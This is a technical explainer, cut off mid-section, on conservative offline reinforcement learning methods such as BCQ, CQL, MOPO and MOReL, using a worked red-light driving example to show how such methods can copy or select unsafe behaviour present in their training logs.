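# Conservative offline reinforcement learning and the unsafe behavior in its training data

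## What are offline learning, conservatism and cost?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions from a numerical reward, usually by trial and error in the environment where it will act. In offline reinforcement learning, the program learns only from a fixed record of past decisions made by people or other programs. This is most appealing where experiments are expensive or dangerous. *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial by Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), gives medicine as an example. It would be unsafe to let a half-trained program treat patients, but hospitals already have the treatment histories of past patients.

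Driving is a similar case, and logs of it already exist. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SinD 2.0*, filmed six signalized intersections in four Chinese cities from drones, matched the tracks of about 53,000 road users to the state of the traffic lights, and labeled traffic violations. Mild rule-breaking is common in such records. Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues (2022), in *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior*, studied a large American driving log from the self-driving company Waymo. They found that, excluding slow vehicles, drivers kept strictly to the speed limit a little over 60 percent of the time, though severe speeding was very rare. Red-light running is harder to count. *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset* (2025) assumes that it is rare in reality, and the measured rate falls with either a stricter definition of a violation or better estimates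 of the light's color.

Suppose a firm trains a driving program on a log of past driving and rewards it for quick progress, and the quickest drivers in the log run red lights. Conservative offline methods keep the program close to what the logged drivers did, because their estimates of how good an action is become unreliable elsewhere. Since the log includes drivers running red lights, staying close to it gives the program no reason to avoid doing the same.

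### The decision problem

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent is in a state $s$ (the car's position and speed, the color of the light, the other traffic) and takes an action $a$, such as braking or holding speed. It then receives a reward $r(s,a)$, here the distance gained, and moves to the next state $s'$. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 percent as much as an immediate one.

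The value function is the discounted reward to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\gamma\,r_1+\gamma^2\,r_2+\gamma^3\,r_3+\cdots\big]$$

where $r_1$ is the reward one step later, $r_2$ the reward two steps later, and so on.

Anyone who knew the values of the best possible policy could act well by choosing the highest-valued action in each state. Q-learning, the family of algorithms behind much of offline reinforcement learning, estimates those values by repeating the Bellman update:

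$$Q(s,a)\;\leftarrow\;r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right]$$

In words, an action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available afterwards. Because the right-hand side contains $Q$ itself, each round computes new estimates from old ones, which is called bootstrapping. In a small problem, where a table can hold an entry for every state and action and the data keep covering all of them, the estimates converge on the true values. Driving has far too many states for a table, so a neural network is used instead. It returns a number for any state and action, including pairs that no driver ever produced. When actions are continuous, like a steering angle, a second network (the actor) learns to output the action to which the value network (the critic) assigns the highest value.

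### The log and its support

An offline dataset is a collection of transitions $(s,a,r,s')$. The policy that produced it is called the behavior policy, written $\beta(a \mid s)$. *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tucker and Nachum, 2019) defines this policy as the distribution of actions that the dataset shows in each state, so even a driving log from thousands of people with different habits has a single behavior policy. If 97 of every 100 drivers stop at a light that has just turned red and 3 drive on, the behavior policy in that state is 97 percent stopping and 3 percent driving on, even if no single driver behaves that way.

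The support of the data is the set of state-action pairs to which the data distribution gives positive probability. Stopping and driving on are both in the support. Swerving across the oncoming lane, which nobody did, is an out-of-distribution action, meaning one that appears rarely or never in the data for that state. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, set a threshold $\varepsilon$ and exclude any action whose probability under the behavior policy falls below it. They also distinguish staying inside the support from reproducing the data's frequencies. Reproducing frequencies is the stricter requirement, and they consider it too strict because if the logged behavior was close to random, the learned policy will be too, even when the data would suffice to learn a good one.

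Rarity in the log is therefore weak protection against a violation that earns high reward. In the red-light example, a program that copies the logged frequencies runs 3 red lights in 100, but a program that only has to stay within the support can run all of them if that earns more reward. Raising $\varepsilon$ above 0.03 would prevent this, but it would also forbid every other action that fewer than 3 percent of drivers took in a given state, including emergency maneuvers.

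### Extrapolation error

Conservative methods stay near the log because of how the Bellman update works, not because of traffic law. A log typically covers a small part of the possible combinations of state and action. Kostrikov, Tompson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Fisher Divergence Critic Regularization* that the value network gets no learning signal on actions outside the log, yet training keeps querying it about those actions.

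When the light has just turned red, many drivers in the log brake and a few drive on. The network's estimates for these actions are about right, at 5 for braking and 6 for driving on, which saves time (the numbers are made up). Swerving across the oncoming lane would end the trip in a crash, so its true value is near 0. But the log has no example of swerving here to pull the estimate toward 0, so the estimate depends on how the network happens to generalize from other inputs, and it could be 9. The update for the previous state then takes the maximum of 5, 6 and 9, so the 9, slightly discounted, becomes part of the estimated value of approaching the junction, an ordinary action that is in the log. The next round of updates spreads the error to the state before that.

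*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) named this extrapolation error and traces it to three sources. First, the log may contain no data for an action. Second, a finite log misrepresents how often each state follows an action. Third, training weights each state-action pair by how often it appears in the log, so a policy that favors uncommon actions relies on the estimates that training has refined least. These errors need not raise estimates on average, but taking the maximum over actions favors estimates that are too high, so even errors that average out to zero produce a lasting overestimate.

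Kumar and colleagues give the arithmetic of the build-up. Write $\zeta_k(s,a)$ for the total error of the estimate after round $k$, and $\delta_k(s,a)$ for the fresh error that the round adds. Then

$$\zeta_k(s,a)\;\le\;\delta_k(s,a)+\gamma\,\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\right]$$

Each round carries over the worst error at the next state, multiplied by the discount factor $\gamma$, and adds a new error. If the new error never exceeds $\delta$, the total can reach $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100\delta$ when $\gamma = 0.99$. The new error tends to be large on unlogged actions because training never reduces it there.

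A program that learns online can correct its error by trying the overrated swerve, preferably in a simulator, and lowering its estimate after the bad result. Fujimoto and colleagues remark that overestimation can even help online, because it leads the program to explore actions it has not tried. A program that learns offline cannot try the swerve, so its estimate stays too high.

The damage shows up in simple simulations. Fujimoto and colleagues simultaneously trained two copies of the same algorithm on one shared dataset, for a simulated one-legged robot. Only one copy chose the actions that went into the dataset, and the other did far worse in every trial. When they instead supplied data from an already trained expert, the offline learner soon drifted to actions the expert never took, and its value estimates diverged. Kumar and colleagues saw the same pattern with expert data for a simulated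 running robot, where the estimated values were enormous but the actual returns were negative. More data did not solve the problem, which rules out overfitting to a small sample as the explanation. Offline learning does not always fail this way. Levine and colleagues cite a robot that learned to grasp objects by Q-learning from about 500,000 logged attempts, although online practice still improved it considerably.

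Conservatism, or pessimism, means lowering the estimated value of poorly covered actions or forbidding them. BCQ restricts the choice to actions that resemble logged ones, CQL lowers the estimates of unlogged ones, and model-based methods subtract a penalty where their model of the environment is uncertain. Behavior regularization, which penalizes or limits how far the learned policy departs from the behavior policy, is also a form of conservatism. In the example, any of these methods, if it works, rules out the swerve and its mistaken estimate of 9. The program then drives through the red light, because the remaining estimates, both accurate, are 6 for doing that and 5 for braking.

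### Cost and the cost limit

The fault in this example can be traced to the reward, since subtracting 2 for every crossing on red would lower the value of driving on to 4, below that of braking. The problem arises when the reward leaves out harm or penalizes it too little, and the right penalty is hard to set in advance. If the penalty is too small, it doesn't change the car's behavior, and if it is too large, the car may barely move.

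Safe reinforcement learning usually handles this by keeping harm in a separate account. A cost $c(s,a)$ records the harm at each step, for instance 1 for each crossing on red and 0 otherwise, and its sum over an episode is the cost return. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a decision problem that adds such a cost and a limit on it. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state the objective as

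$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[R(\tau)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[C(\tau)\right]\le\kappa$$

where $\tau$ is a trajectory (one whole episode), $R(\tau)$ and $C(\tau)$ are its total reward and total cost, and $\kappa$ is the cost limit. A policy counts as safe in this literature when its expected cost return is within $\kappa$, which is a weaker property than the word suggests. With $\kappa = 1$, a car that makes nine clean trips and runs ten lights on the tenth is safe. Only $\kappa = 0$ rules out violations altogether, since costs are never negative and cannot cancel.

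To compare results across tasks with different limits, Liu and colleagues report the normalized cost,

$$C_{\text{normalized}}=\frac{C_{\pi}+\epsilon}{\kappa+\epsilon}$$

where $C_\pi$ is the policy's measured cost return and $\epsilon$ is a positive number that keeps the fraction defined when $\kappa$ is zero. Apart from that correction it is simply cost divided by limit. Thirty violations against a limit of ten give a normalized cost of about 3, and anything above 1 breaks the limit.

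Someone still has to decide what the cost measures. Li and colleagues label violations in their intersection data, but they also extract 32,682 safety-critical events, in which two road users are within 3 seconds of colliding or one reaches a spot less than 3 seconds after the other has left it. Running a red light at an empty junction is a violation but not a safety-critical event, while two drivers with a green light can cause a safety-critical event without committing a violation. A policy can therefore satisfy a limit on either cost and fail badly on the other.

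### Four kinds of log

How much harmful behavior a conservative learner picks up depends on what its log contains. In a safe-only log, every driver stops at red, so staying near the data mostly means stopping at red. A labeled mixed log contains both stops and violations, with a cost for each step. Liu and colleagues built their benchmark this way, with more than 75,000 trajectories from 38 simulated tasks, nine of them driving. The cost labels help only methods that use them, and a plain conservative method uses only reward and coverage.

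An unlabeled mixed log records the same behavior as a labeled one but has no cost column. Much ordinary data will lack one because people kept the records for other purposes, and Liu and colleagues note that conventional offline benchmarks also lack explicit safety constraints. If the state includes the color of the traffic light, an engineer can write a rule to compute the cost afterwards. If it doesn't, a legal crossing and an illegal one may look identical.

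The worst case is a risky log, in which most trajectories are unsafe and well rewarded, as when a delivery firm records its fastest couriers. Liu and colleagues plot each trajectory's total reward against its total cost and describe those high on both as tempting but risky for an offline learner. Such trajectories make up most of a risky log. Both reward and behavior regularization then favor violations, the latter because the behavior policy mostly commits them.

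### Harm outside the data and harm inside it

A learned policy can thus do harm in two different ways. The first is by straying from the data, like the car that swerves because of an invented 9. These mistakes compound, because one mistake leads to unfamiliar states where the policy makes more. Levine and colleagues consider a learner that has the correct action for every logged state and errs in those states at a rate $\epsilon$. Over a trip of $H$ steps, the best possible bound on its expected number of mistakes grows with $H^2\epsilon$. If the learner could collect corrections along its own route, the bound would grow only with $H\epsilon$. Conservatism addresses the harm from straying, which is a good reason to want it.

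The car that runs the red light is doing something that drivers in its training data also did. Its value estimates can already be correct about the reward, so better estimates do not help, and more data from the same drivers only adds evidence that driving on is faster. Stronger conservatism keeps the car's behavior closer to that of those drivers, which helps if nearly all of them stop at red lights but hurts if most do not.

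Offline learning can also overestimate the value of a logged action when the harm it causes is rare. Most red-light crossings end without a collision, so a log with a few hundred crossings may contain no collisions. The estimated value of crossing will then be too high, even if the reward function penalizes crashes severely and the action is well within the data's support. A conservative method that measures only how often drivers crossed will treat the action as adequately covered.

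## How do BCQ, CQL and model-uncertainty penalties keep a policy near its data?

Suppose the delivery firm whose fastest couriers run red lights corrects its reward by deducting the expected fines, so that stopping now earns more than driving on. The firm's log holds 1,000 arrivals at a junction just after the light turned red. In 800 of them the courier drove on, for a reward of 9, and in 200 the courier stopped, for a reward of 10. Nobody turned into the side street before the junction to wait there, which would also have been safe. For simplicity, the episode ends after this one choice, so an action's value is its reward.

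A policy that always took whichever of the two logged actions had the higher reward would stop every time. Some standard conservative methods, at plausible settings, would learn to drive on instead, depending on how each one measures closeness to the data.

### BCQ restricts the choice of action

BCQ stands for batch-constrained deep Q-learning, "batch" being an older name for a fixed dataset. Fujimoto and colleagues designed it for continuous actions such as steering angles, where nobody can list the options and strike out the unfamiliar ones. Instead, they train a generative model $G$ on the log. It compresses each logged action into a short code and learns to rebuild the action from the code and the state. Random codes then yield new actions that resemble what drivers did in that state. To pick an action, BCQ draws $n$ candidates from this model, lets a second network adjust each one slightly,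 and takes the candidate with the highest estimated value:

$$\pi(s)=\underset{a_i+\xi(s,a_i)}{\arg\max}\;Q\big(s,\,a_i+\xi(s,a_i)\big),\qquad a_1,\dots,a_n\sim G(s)$$

where the adjustment $\xi$ lies between $-\Phi$ and $\Phi$. With one candidate and no adjustment, BCQ merely copies the log. With unlimited candidates and a $\Phi$ as wide as the whole range of actions, it turns back into Q-learning.

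The Bellman update uses the same restricted choice, so an invented value for swerving is unlikely to enter the estimates. BCQ also trains two value networks and gives more weight to the lower of their estimates. The networks tend to differ most where data are thin, so this weighting lowers the value of actions that lead to unfamiliar states.

If the generative model is accurate, it proposes each action about as often as drivers took it, so the policy's choice depends heavily on the number of draws, $n$. At the junction, ten draws include at least one stop with probability $1-0.8^{10}$, about 89 percent, and the value network then ranks the stop highest. The policy can therefore usually choose a good action that only a minority of drivers took, but with enough draws it can also choose a bad one. If 3 drivers in 100 run the light and doing so earns a higher return, ten draws include a violation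 26 percent of the time, and a hundred draws do so 95 percent of the time.

The version for short lists of actions is stricter. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, train a network to estimate the probability $\hat\beta(a \mid s)$ of each action in the log. They keep an action only if it is common enough relative to the most common one:

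$$\frac{\hat\beta(a\mid s)}{\max_{a'}\hat\beta(a'\mid s)}>0.3$$

Among the actions that pass, the policy takes the one with the highest value. The threshold of 0.3 comes from experiments on Atari video games. A threshold of 0 gives Q-learning, and a threshold of 1 gives imitation. Because the test is relative to the most common action, an action that 10 percent of drivers took can pass easily if the other drivers were spread over nine other maneuvers, but fail if they all chose the same one.

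At the red light, driving on scores $0.8/0.8 = 1$, stopping scores $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$, and the side street scores 0. Only driving on meets the threshold, so the car runs the light every time, even if the value network correctly estimates that stopping is worth 10 and driving on 9. With a threshold of 0.2, stopping would also pass, and the car would stop every time. Its behavior at red lights therefore depends on a setting that engineers chose to control estimation error.

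BCQ's filter helped in the Atari experiments. Fujimoto and colleagues had a partly trained game-playing network collect 10 million transitions, with random moves mixed in, and trained several offline methods on that log. BCQ beat the others in all nine games. In most games, however, it only matched the same network playing without the random moves, and they call this "closer to robust imitation" than to true offline learning, at least where the log contains little exploration.

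The threshold explains much of that result. In most episodes, 20 percent of the moves were random. In a game with six possible actions, the network's preferred action then has a probability of about 0.83 and each of the others about 0.03, a ratio of 0.04. If the estimated probabilities are accurate, only the preferred action passes the threshold, so the value network has no effect on the choice. Removing the rare moves improved play in Atari because they were noise, but in the firm's log the rare move is stopping at a red light, and the same threshold could remove it.

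### CQL lowers and raises the values

CQL, or conservative Q-learning, leaves every action available and changes the estimates instead. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, begin with the usual training objective, the squared gap between the value estimate $Q(s,a)$ and its Bellman target, written $\hat y(s,a)$ here. They add two terms:

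$$\min_Q\;\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\mu}\big[Q(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\hat\beta}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-\hat y(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

The term with $\mu$ lowers the values of actions that the current policy favors, and the term with $\hat\beta$ raises the values of actions in the log. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of both.

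In a problem small enough for a table, the effect on each entry follows from setting the derivative to zero. For one state and action this gives $\alpha(\mu-\hat\beta)+\hat\beta(Q-\hat y)=0$, and therefore

$$Q(s,a)=\hat y(s,a)-\alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a\mid s)}{\hat\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right)$$

An action loses value if the policy picks it more often than the logged drivers did, and gains value if the policy picks it less often. For an action with no examples in the log, such as the swerve, no squared-error term counters the penalty, so its estimated value falls without limit as long as $\mu$ gives it any weight. This is intended, but the same formula also raises the value of a harmful action that dominates the log as soon as the policy begins to avoid it.

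Kumar and colleagues accept that the values of common actions may be too high. A simpler version, with only the lowering term, underestimates the value of every action if $\alpha$ is large enough, which they consider more pessimistic than necessary. For the version with both terms, they prove that, with high probability, the policy's estimated average value does not exceed its true average value when $\mu$ is the policy itself and $\alpha$ is large enough to cover the sampling error.

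They also prove that this version amounts to maximizing

$$J(\pi,\hat M)-\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\hat\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right)\right]$$

where $J(\pi,\hat M)$ is the policy's discounted return in $\hat M$, a reconstruction of the environment from the logged transitions, and the average runs over the states that the policy visits there. The sum over actions measures how far the policy's frequencies are from those in the log. It is zero when they match and grows without limit as the policy shifts probability to actions the log lacks. So CQL, which never asks anyone to model the behavior policy, still ends up paying the learner to resemble it.

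Let $p$ be the probability of stopping at the red light. With a single decision there is no future to discount, so the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ equals 1, and the objective is

$$10p+9(1-p)-\alpha\left(\frac{p^2}{0.2}+\frac{(1-p)^2}{0.8}-1\right)$$

Its derivative is zero when $1=\alpha(12.5p-2.5)$, which gives

$$p=0.2+\frac{0.08}{\alpha}$$

up to a maximum of 1. With $\alpha=1$, the car stops 28 percent of the time. The couriers stopped 20 percent of the time, so a reward that favors stopping has bought eight percentage points. Only when $\alpha$ falls to 0.1 does the car always stop. These values of $\alpha$ mean little apart from the scale of the reward. If stopping earned 10 points more instead of 1, the car would always stop at $\alpha=1$ as well.

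Most of the paper's experiments use a variant in which $\mu$ weights each action in proportion to $\exp Q(s,a)$. The lowering term then becomes $\log\sum_a\exp Q(s,a)$, which behaves like a smoothed maximum. Solving the derivative condition for this variant at the junction, again with $\alpha=1$, gives learned values of about 8.93 for stopping and 9.27 for driving on. This reverses their order, so a policy that takes the highest-valued action now runs the light every time. It would still stop if $\alpha$ were below about 0.53. A neural network trained on many states would not learn exactly these values, but the term would shift them in the same direction.

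This variant also complicates the claim that conservatism ignores what an action does, because $\mu$ depends on the value estimates and therefore on the reward. Changing the reward changes the penalty too. But if the firm records harm separately from the reward, by adding a column to its log that marks all 800 crossings as violations, then $\hat\beta$, the Bellman targets and $\mu$ stay the same, and so do the learned values.

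### MOPO and MOReL penalize an uncertain model

Model-based methods first learn a model of the environment, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and then train the policy on the model's predictions. The policy can then exploit the model's mistakes, for instance by moving into states where the model wrongly predicts a high reward. Two groups published remedies in 2020.

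Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, train an ensemble of networks, several copies that learn separately from the same log. Each network predicts a bell curve over the next state and reward. The policy practices on short imagined sequences that begin in logged states, and it receives a reduced reward there:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $u$ estimates the model's error and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If $u$ really is an upper bound on the error, and $\lambda$ has the value their theory prescribes, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

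$$J(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\sup_{\pi}\big\{J(\pi)-2\lambda\,U(\pi)\big\}$$

where $J$ is the true return and $U(\pi)$ is the total discounted $u$ that policy $\pi$ collects in the model. The behavior policy mostly visits places that the model knows, so its $U$ should be small and the learned policy should do about as well as it did, or better. "As well" refers to reward. For couriers who earn a lot by running lights, the guarantee is that the program will earn about as much.

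In practice nobody has a true bound on the error, so the original MOPO sets $u$ to the largest spread that any single network in the ensemble predicts. Yu and colleagues wanted this number to cover both uncertainty from limited data and the environment's randomness, and they concede that it has no theoretical guarantee. Later descriptions often say instead that $u$ measures how far the networks disagree. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style survey, describes it that way and attributes the uncertainty to a lack of data.

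The choice of penalty affects which harmful actions are discouraged. Crossings on red may end in many different ways, depending on who else is in the junction, so the predicted spread could stay wide even after 800 examples, and MOPO would then discourage crossing. Because MOPO penalizes unpredictability rather than harm, it would equally discourage a safe maneuver in erratic traffic, and it would not penalize a harm that takes the same course every time, such as a car that always forces pedestrians back onto the curb. A penalty on disagreement alone would not discourage crossing even when its outcomes are unpredictable, once the networks had trained on enough examples to predict the same odds. The later paper *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work on Real Robots* (2025) moves in that direction, adapting MOPO to penalize the uncertainty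 that stems from limited data.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) instead classifies each state-action pair as known or unknown. It trains four networks to predict the next state, and if any two predictions differ by more than a set threshold, the pair counts as unknown. In the model, an unknown pair leads to an artificial state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and which gives a large negative reward at every step. Known pairs keep their ordinary reward. The policy therefore learns to avoid unknown pairs and the paths that lead to them.

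In their experiments, when they trained policies in a learned model without the safeguard, performance on three of the four simulated robots could collapse after a few hundred rounds of improvement because the policy had begun to exploit the model's errors. With HALT, performance improved nearly steadily. The return inside the pessimistic model never rose much above the return in the real simulator, so the model could serve as a cautious forecast of reward.

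How a penalty on uncertainty would treat the red light depends on how fast uncertainty shrinks with data. Neither method counts examples, but a count is a reasonable stand-in. The error of an average usually falls with the square root of the number of observations, and Kumar and colleagues use the same rate to bound the sampling error in CQL. Suppose the penalty is $40/\sqrt{n}$ for an action with $n$ examples. Then

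$$\text{stopping: }10-\frac{40}{\sqrt{200}}\approx7.17\qquad\qquad\text{driving on: }9-\frac{40}{\sqrt{800}}\approx7.59$$

and the car drives on. The constant 40 is made up, and any constant above about 28 gives the same order.

With a hundred times as many arrivals in the same proportions, the penalties shrink to a tenth of their size, and stopping scores higher, 9.72 to 8.86. The extra data does not change the result for BCQ or CQL. The ratio for stopping is still 0.25, below BCQ's threshold, and CQL's penalized objective still gives 28 percent at $\alpha=1$. An engineer could lower $\alpha$ as the data grow, since the theory then requires a smaller value, but CQL does not make this adjustment automatically.

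MOReL would probably get this junction right from the start. If 200 examples are enough for the four networks to agree in their predictions about stopping, both actions count as known and keep their rewards, and the policy chooses the one worth 10. Conservatism causes harm here only when it still treats actions differently after the log covers them well.

BCQ drops the side street and CQL lowers its value because no courier ever turned there, but MOPO or MOReL could choose it if the learned model predicts the turn accurately from similar turns elsewhere. Yu and colleagues wanted MOPO to be able to go beyond the logged actions, and tested this with a simulated robot whose log contained only running. They replaced the reward with one for running while jumping as high as possible. The best logged sequence scored about 1,809 on the new reward, MOPO reached 4,017, and none of the methods that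 tie the policy to logged actions scored above 1,070. A program that can leave its logged actions may find the safe side street, but it may equally find a profitable shortcut across a pavement that no courier ever tried, provided that the model predicts the drive across it with confidence.

### BRAC and TD3+BC penalize distance directly

Many other methods subtract a penalty for the policy's distance from the behavior policy. BRAC, the framework that Wu and colleagues built to compare such methods, can apply this penalty in two places. If the penalty is included in the value function, it accumulates over future steps, so the policy avoids states in which it would later have to depart from the logged behavior. If it is applied only when the policy is updated, it discourages departures in the current state and ignores later ones.

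Wu and colleagues reproduced earlier methods inside this framework and found that many of the methods' more elaborate parts were unnecessary. One of these methods, BEAR (Kumar and colleagues, 2019), tries to keep the policy within the support of the data by raising a penalty whenever the policy is further from the data than a set limit. The policy almost never met the recommended limit, so the penalty kept rising throughout training. Training can therefore be much more conservative than the stated limit suggests. A fixed penalty did slightly better.

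A common choice of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of the policy's action probabilities to those in the log. With this penalty, the best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to its logged frequency times $\exp(r/\alpha)$. With $\alpha=1$, the car stops at the junction about 40 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent under CQL's penalized objective. Both figures lie between the couriers' 20 percent and the 100 percent that would maximize reward.

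TD3+BC is the simplest method of this family. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, took an existing online algorithm called TD3 and added one term to its policy update (they also rescaled the states):

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[w\,Q\big(s,\pi(s)\big)-\big(\pi(s)-a\big)^2\Big]$$

The weight $w$ balances estimated value against the squared distance from the logged action $a$. On standard tests, this method matched the leading methods in less than half their running time. Because the policy outputs a single action per state, the squared-distance term pulls it toward the average of what the drivers did. Suppose the log contains 200 stops at a junction, coded as 0, and 800 crossings at full speed, coded as 1. The average squared distance is then smallest at 0.8. If that term dominates, the car enters the junction at 80 percent of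 full speed, an action outside the support of the data because no courier in the log ever took it.

Fujimoto and Gu also found that policies from every offline method they tested varied widely from one episode to the next, even after training, while the online version of the same algorithm behaved consistently. They suspect that small deviations lead the policy into states that are not in the log. Where harm comes from occasional bad episodes, a good average return does not show that a policy is safe.

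### The same numbers with the counts reversed

None of these formulas includes a term for harm. BCQ's filter uses the frequency of an action, CQL and BRAC compare the policy's action frequencies with those in the log, TD3+BC measures distance from logged actions, and MOPO and MOReL estimate how well a model predicts. Marking an action as harmful changes none of these quantities. The reward can still discourage the action, but the conservative term may outweigh it, as in the red-light example.

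The outcome would be different if the couriers had mostly obeyed the law. In the table, the rewards are still 10 for stopping and 9 for driving on, and only the counts are swapped.

| Method | 800 drove on, 200 stopped | 200 drove on, 800 stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete BCQ, threshold 0.3 | Never stops | Always stops |
| CQL's penalized objective, $\alpha=1$ | Stops 28% of the time | Stops 88% of the time |
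| Count penalty $40/\sqrt{n}$ | Drives on (7.59 against 7.17) | Stops (8.59 against 6.17) |
| MOReL, if 200 examples make an action known | Always stops | Always stops |

In the right-hand column, the reward and the log both favor stopping, so conservatism is not needed. It helps if the firm has not repaired its reward. Suppose driving on earns a reward of 10, stopping earns 9, and the log contains 800 stops. A policy that only maximized reward would run every light. Discrete BCQ runs none, because the violation now has the ratio of 0.25. With the count penalty, stopping scores 7.59 and driving on scores 7.17. These figures match the first example with the two actions swapped, and the formulas would give them for any two actions with those counts and rewards.

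The methods protect unevenly against a bad reward. In this case, CQL's policy runs 28 percent of the lights, compared with 20 percent in the log, because its penalized objective still gives some weight to reward. MOReL's policy runs all of them. MOReL classifies both actions as known, so its penalty applies to neither and can't offset the bad reward, just as it didn't interfere with the good reward earlier.

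Some of the original papers mention in passing that safety depends on safely collected data. Yu and colleagues say that offline learning could reduce the risk of crashes by using driving data from "a safe behavioral policy". Kidambi and colleagues write of "a safely collected dataset". Both papers also warn that a badly designed reward can lead to harm. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presents a theorem, covering MOPO and a variant of MOReL, on how far the choice of data can make up for a bad reward.

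### Copying harm and selecting it

A conservative learner can pick up harm from its data in two ways, and CQL's penalized objective separates them neatly. Take a state with two logged actions. Let $b$ be the share of drivers who took the harmful one and $\Delta$ the extra reward it earns, which is negative if harm costs reward. The same calculation as before gives the probability that the learned policy takes the harmful action:

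$$p_{\text{harm}}=b+\frac{b(1-b)\,\Delta}{2\alpha}$$

with limits at 0 and 1. The first part, $b$, is imitation. The second part shifts the policy toward whichever action pays more. With the repaired reward, $b=0.8$ and $\Delta=-1$, and the car runs 72 percent of the lights at $\alpha=1$. It does so because the couriers did, and against the reward.

When an unsafe action earns more reward, the policy takes it more often than the drivers did. Suppose 300 of 1,000 couriers run a red light and receive a reward of 10, while the rest stop and receive 9. In discrete BCQ, the probability of running the light relative to stopping is $0.3/0.7=0.43$, which passes the threshold. Because running the light also has the higher value, the policy runs every light. Under CQL's penalized objective, the policy runs 40.5 percent of lights at $\alpha=1$ and 100 percent at $\alpha=0.1$.

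These methods are designed to select the highest-reward behavior that the data supports. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic environment with a log of complete trajectories, a tabular version of BCQ converges to the highest-reward policy that uses only logged transitions. From any logged state, this policy earns at least as much reward as the behavior policy. If reward rises with harm, it is also the most harmful policy the data can support.

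The learned policy may even be more harmful than any single logged trip. Suppose a route has ten lights and each courier runs each one independently with probability 0.3. The probability of a trip with ten violations is $0.3^{10}$, about six in a million, so a log of a few thousand trips will almost certainly contain none. A policy trained with discrete BCQ makes that trip every time, because the filter checks each action separately and running the light has enough support in the data to pass at every junction.

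Experiments confirm that these methods can pick out the high-reward behavior in a mixed log. Fujimoto and colleagues trained BCQ on data from an expert that moved at random 30 percent of the time and had noise added to its other actions, and BCQ did much better than this noisy demonstrator. Kumar and colleagues trained CQL on a one-legged robot's log that mixed random and expert behavior. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert about 100, CQL scored 110.5 and plain imitation 10.1. In mazes where success requires joining pieces of different trajectories, imitation scored 0 on the two medium-sized ones, while CQL scored 61 and 54. None of these tests involved harm, but they show that the learner can find and combine the highest-reward behavior in a log, which is running red lights when the log comes from reckless couriers.

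The two routes require opposite adjustments. If the policy is copying a harm that the reward already discourages, weaker conservatism helps, though it gives less protection from extrapolation error elsewhere. In the first example, lowering $\alpha$ to 0.1 made the car always stop. If the policy is choosing harm because the reward favors it, stronger conservatism helps, but only until the policy matches the log. With 300 violations in 1,000, no value of $\alpha$ brings the rate below 30 percent.

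An engineer who can count violations can often tell whether they come from selection or imitation by comparing the learned policy's violation rate with the log's. A rate well above the log's suggests selection, although drift into unfamiliar states may also raise it. A rate near or just below the log's, under a reward that penalizes the violation, suggests imitation. In a risky log, where 80 percent of couriers run the light and earn more for it, the formula gives a violation rate of at least 80 percent for every positive $\alpha$, so tuning the conservatism cannot make the car safer than the couriers.

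## When does staying near the data make a policy safe?

The usual safety argument for conservatism is that untried actions are the dangerous ones. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) applies this argument to driving, where a pessimistic vehicle avoids risky maneuvers that appear too rarely in the training data. The argument does not cover a maneuver that appears in the data hundreds of times, like the couriers' red-light crossings.

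Anqi Li, Dipendra Misra, Andrey Kolobov and Ching-An Cheng make a stronger case in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, on a log whose episodes last 457 steps on average. The usual reward favors staying upright and moving forward, but they reversed the sign of every reward in the log, which should have made falling immediately the best strategy. The learned policy still kept the hopper upright for an average of 998 steps out of a possible 1,000.

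### A constraint that nobody wrote down

Their explanation is that pessimism adds a hidden constraint to the learning problem. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the probability of a state-action pair in the data distribution, and let $\tilde r$ be the logged reward, whether right or wrong. Define a cost that is 1 outside the support and 0 inside it:

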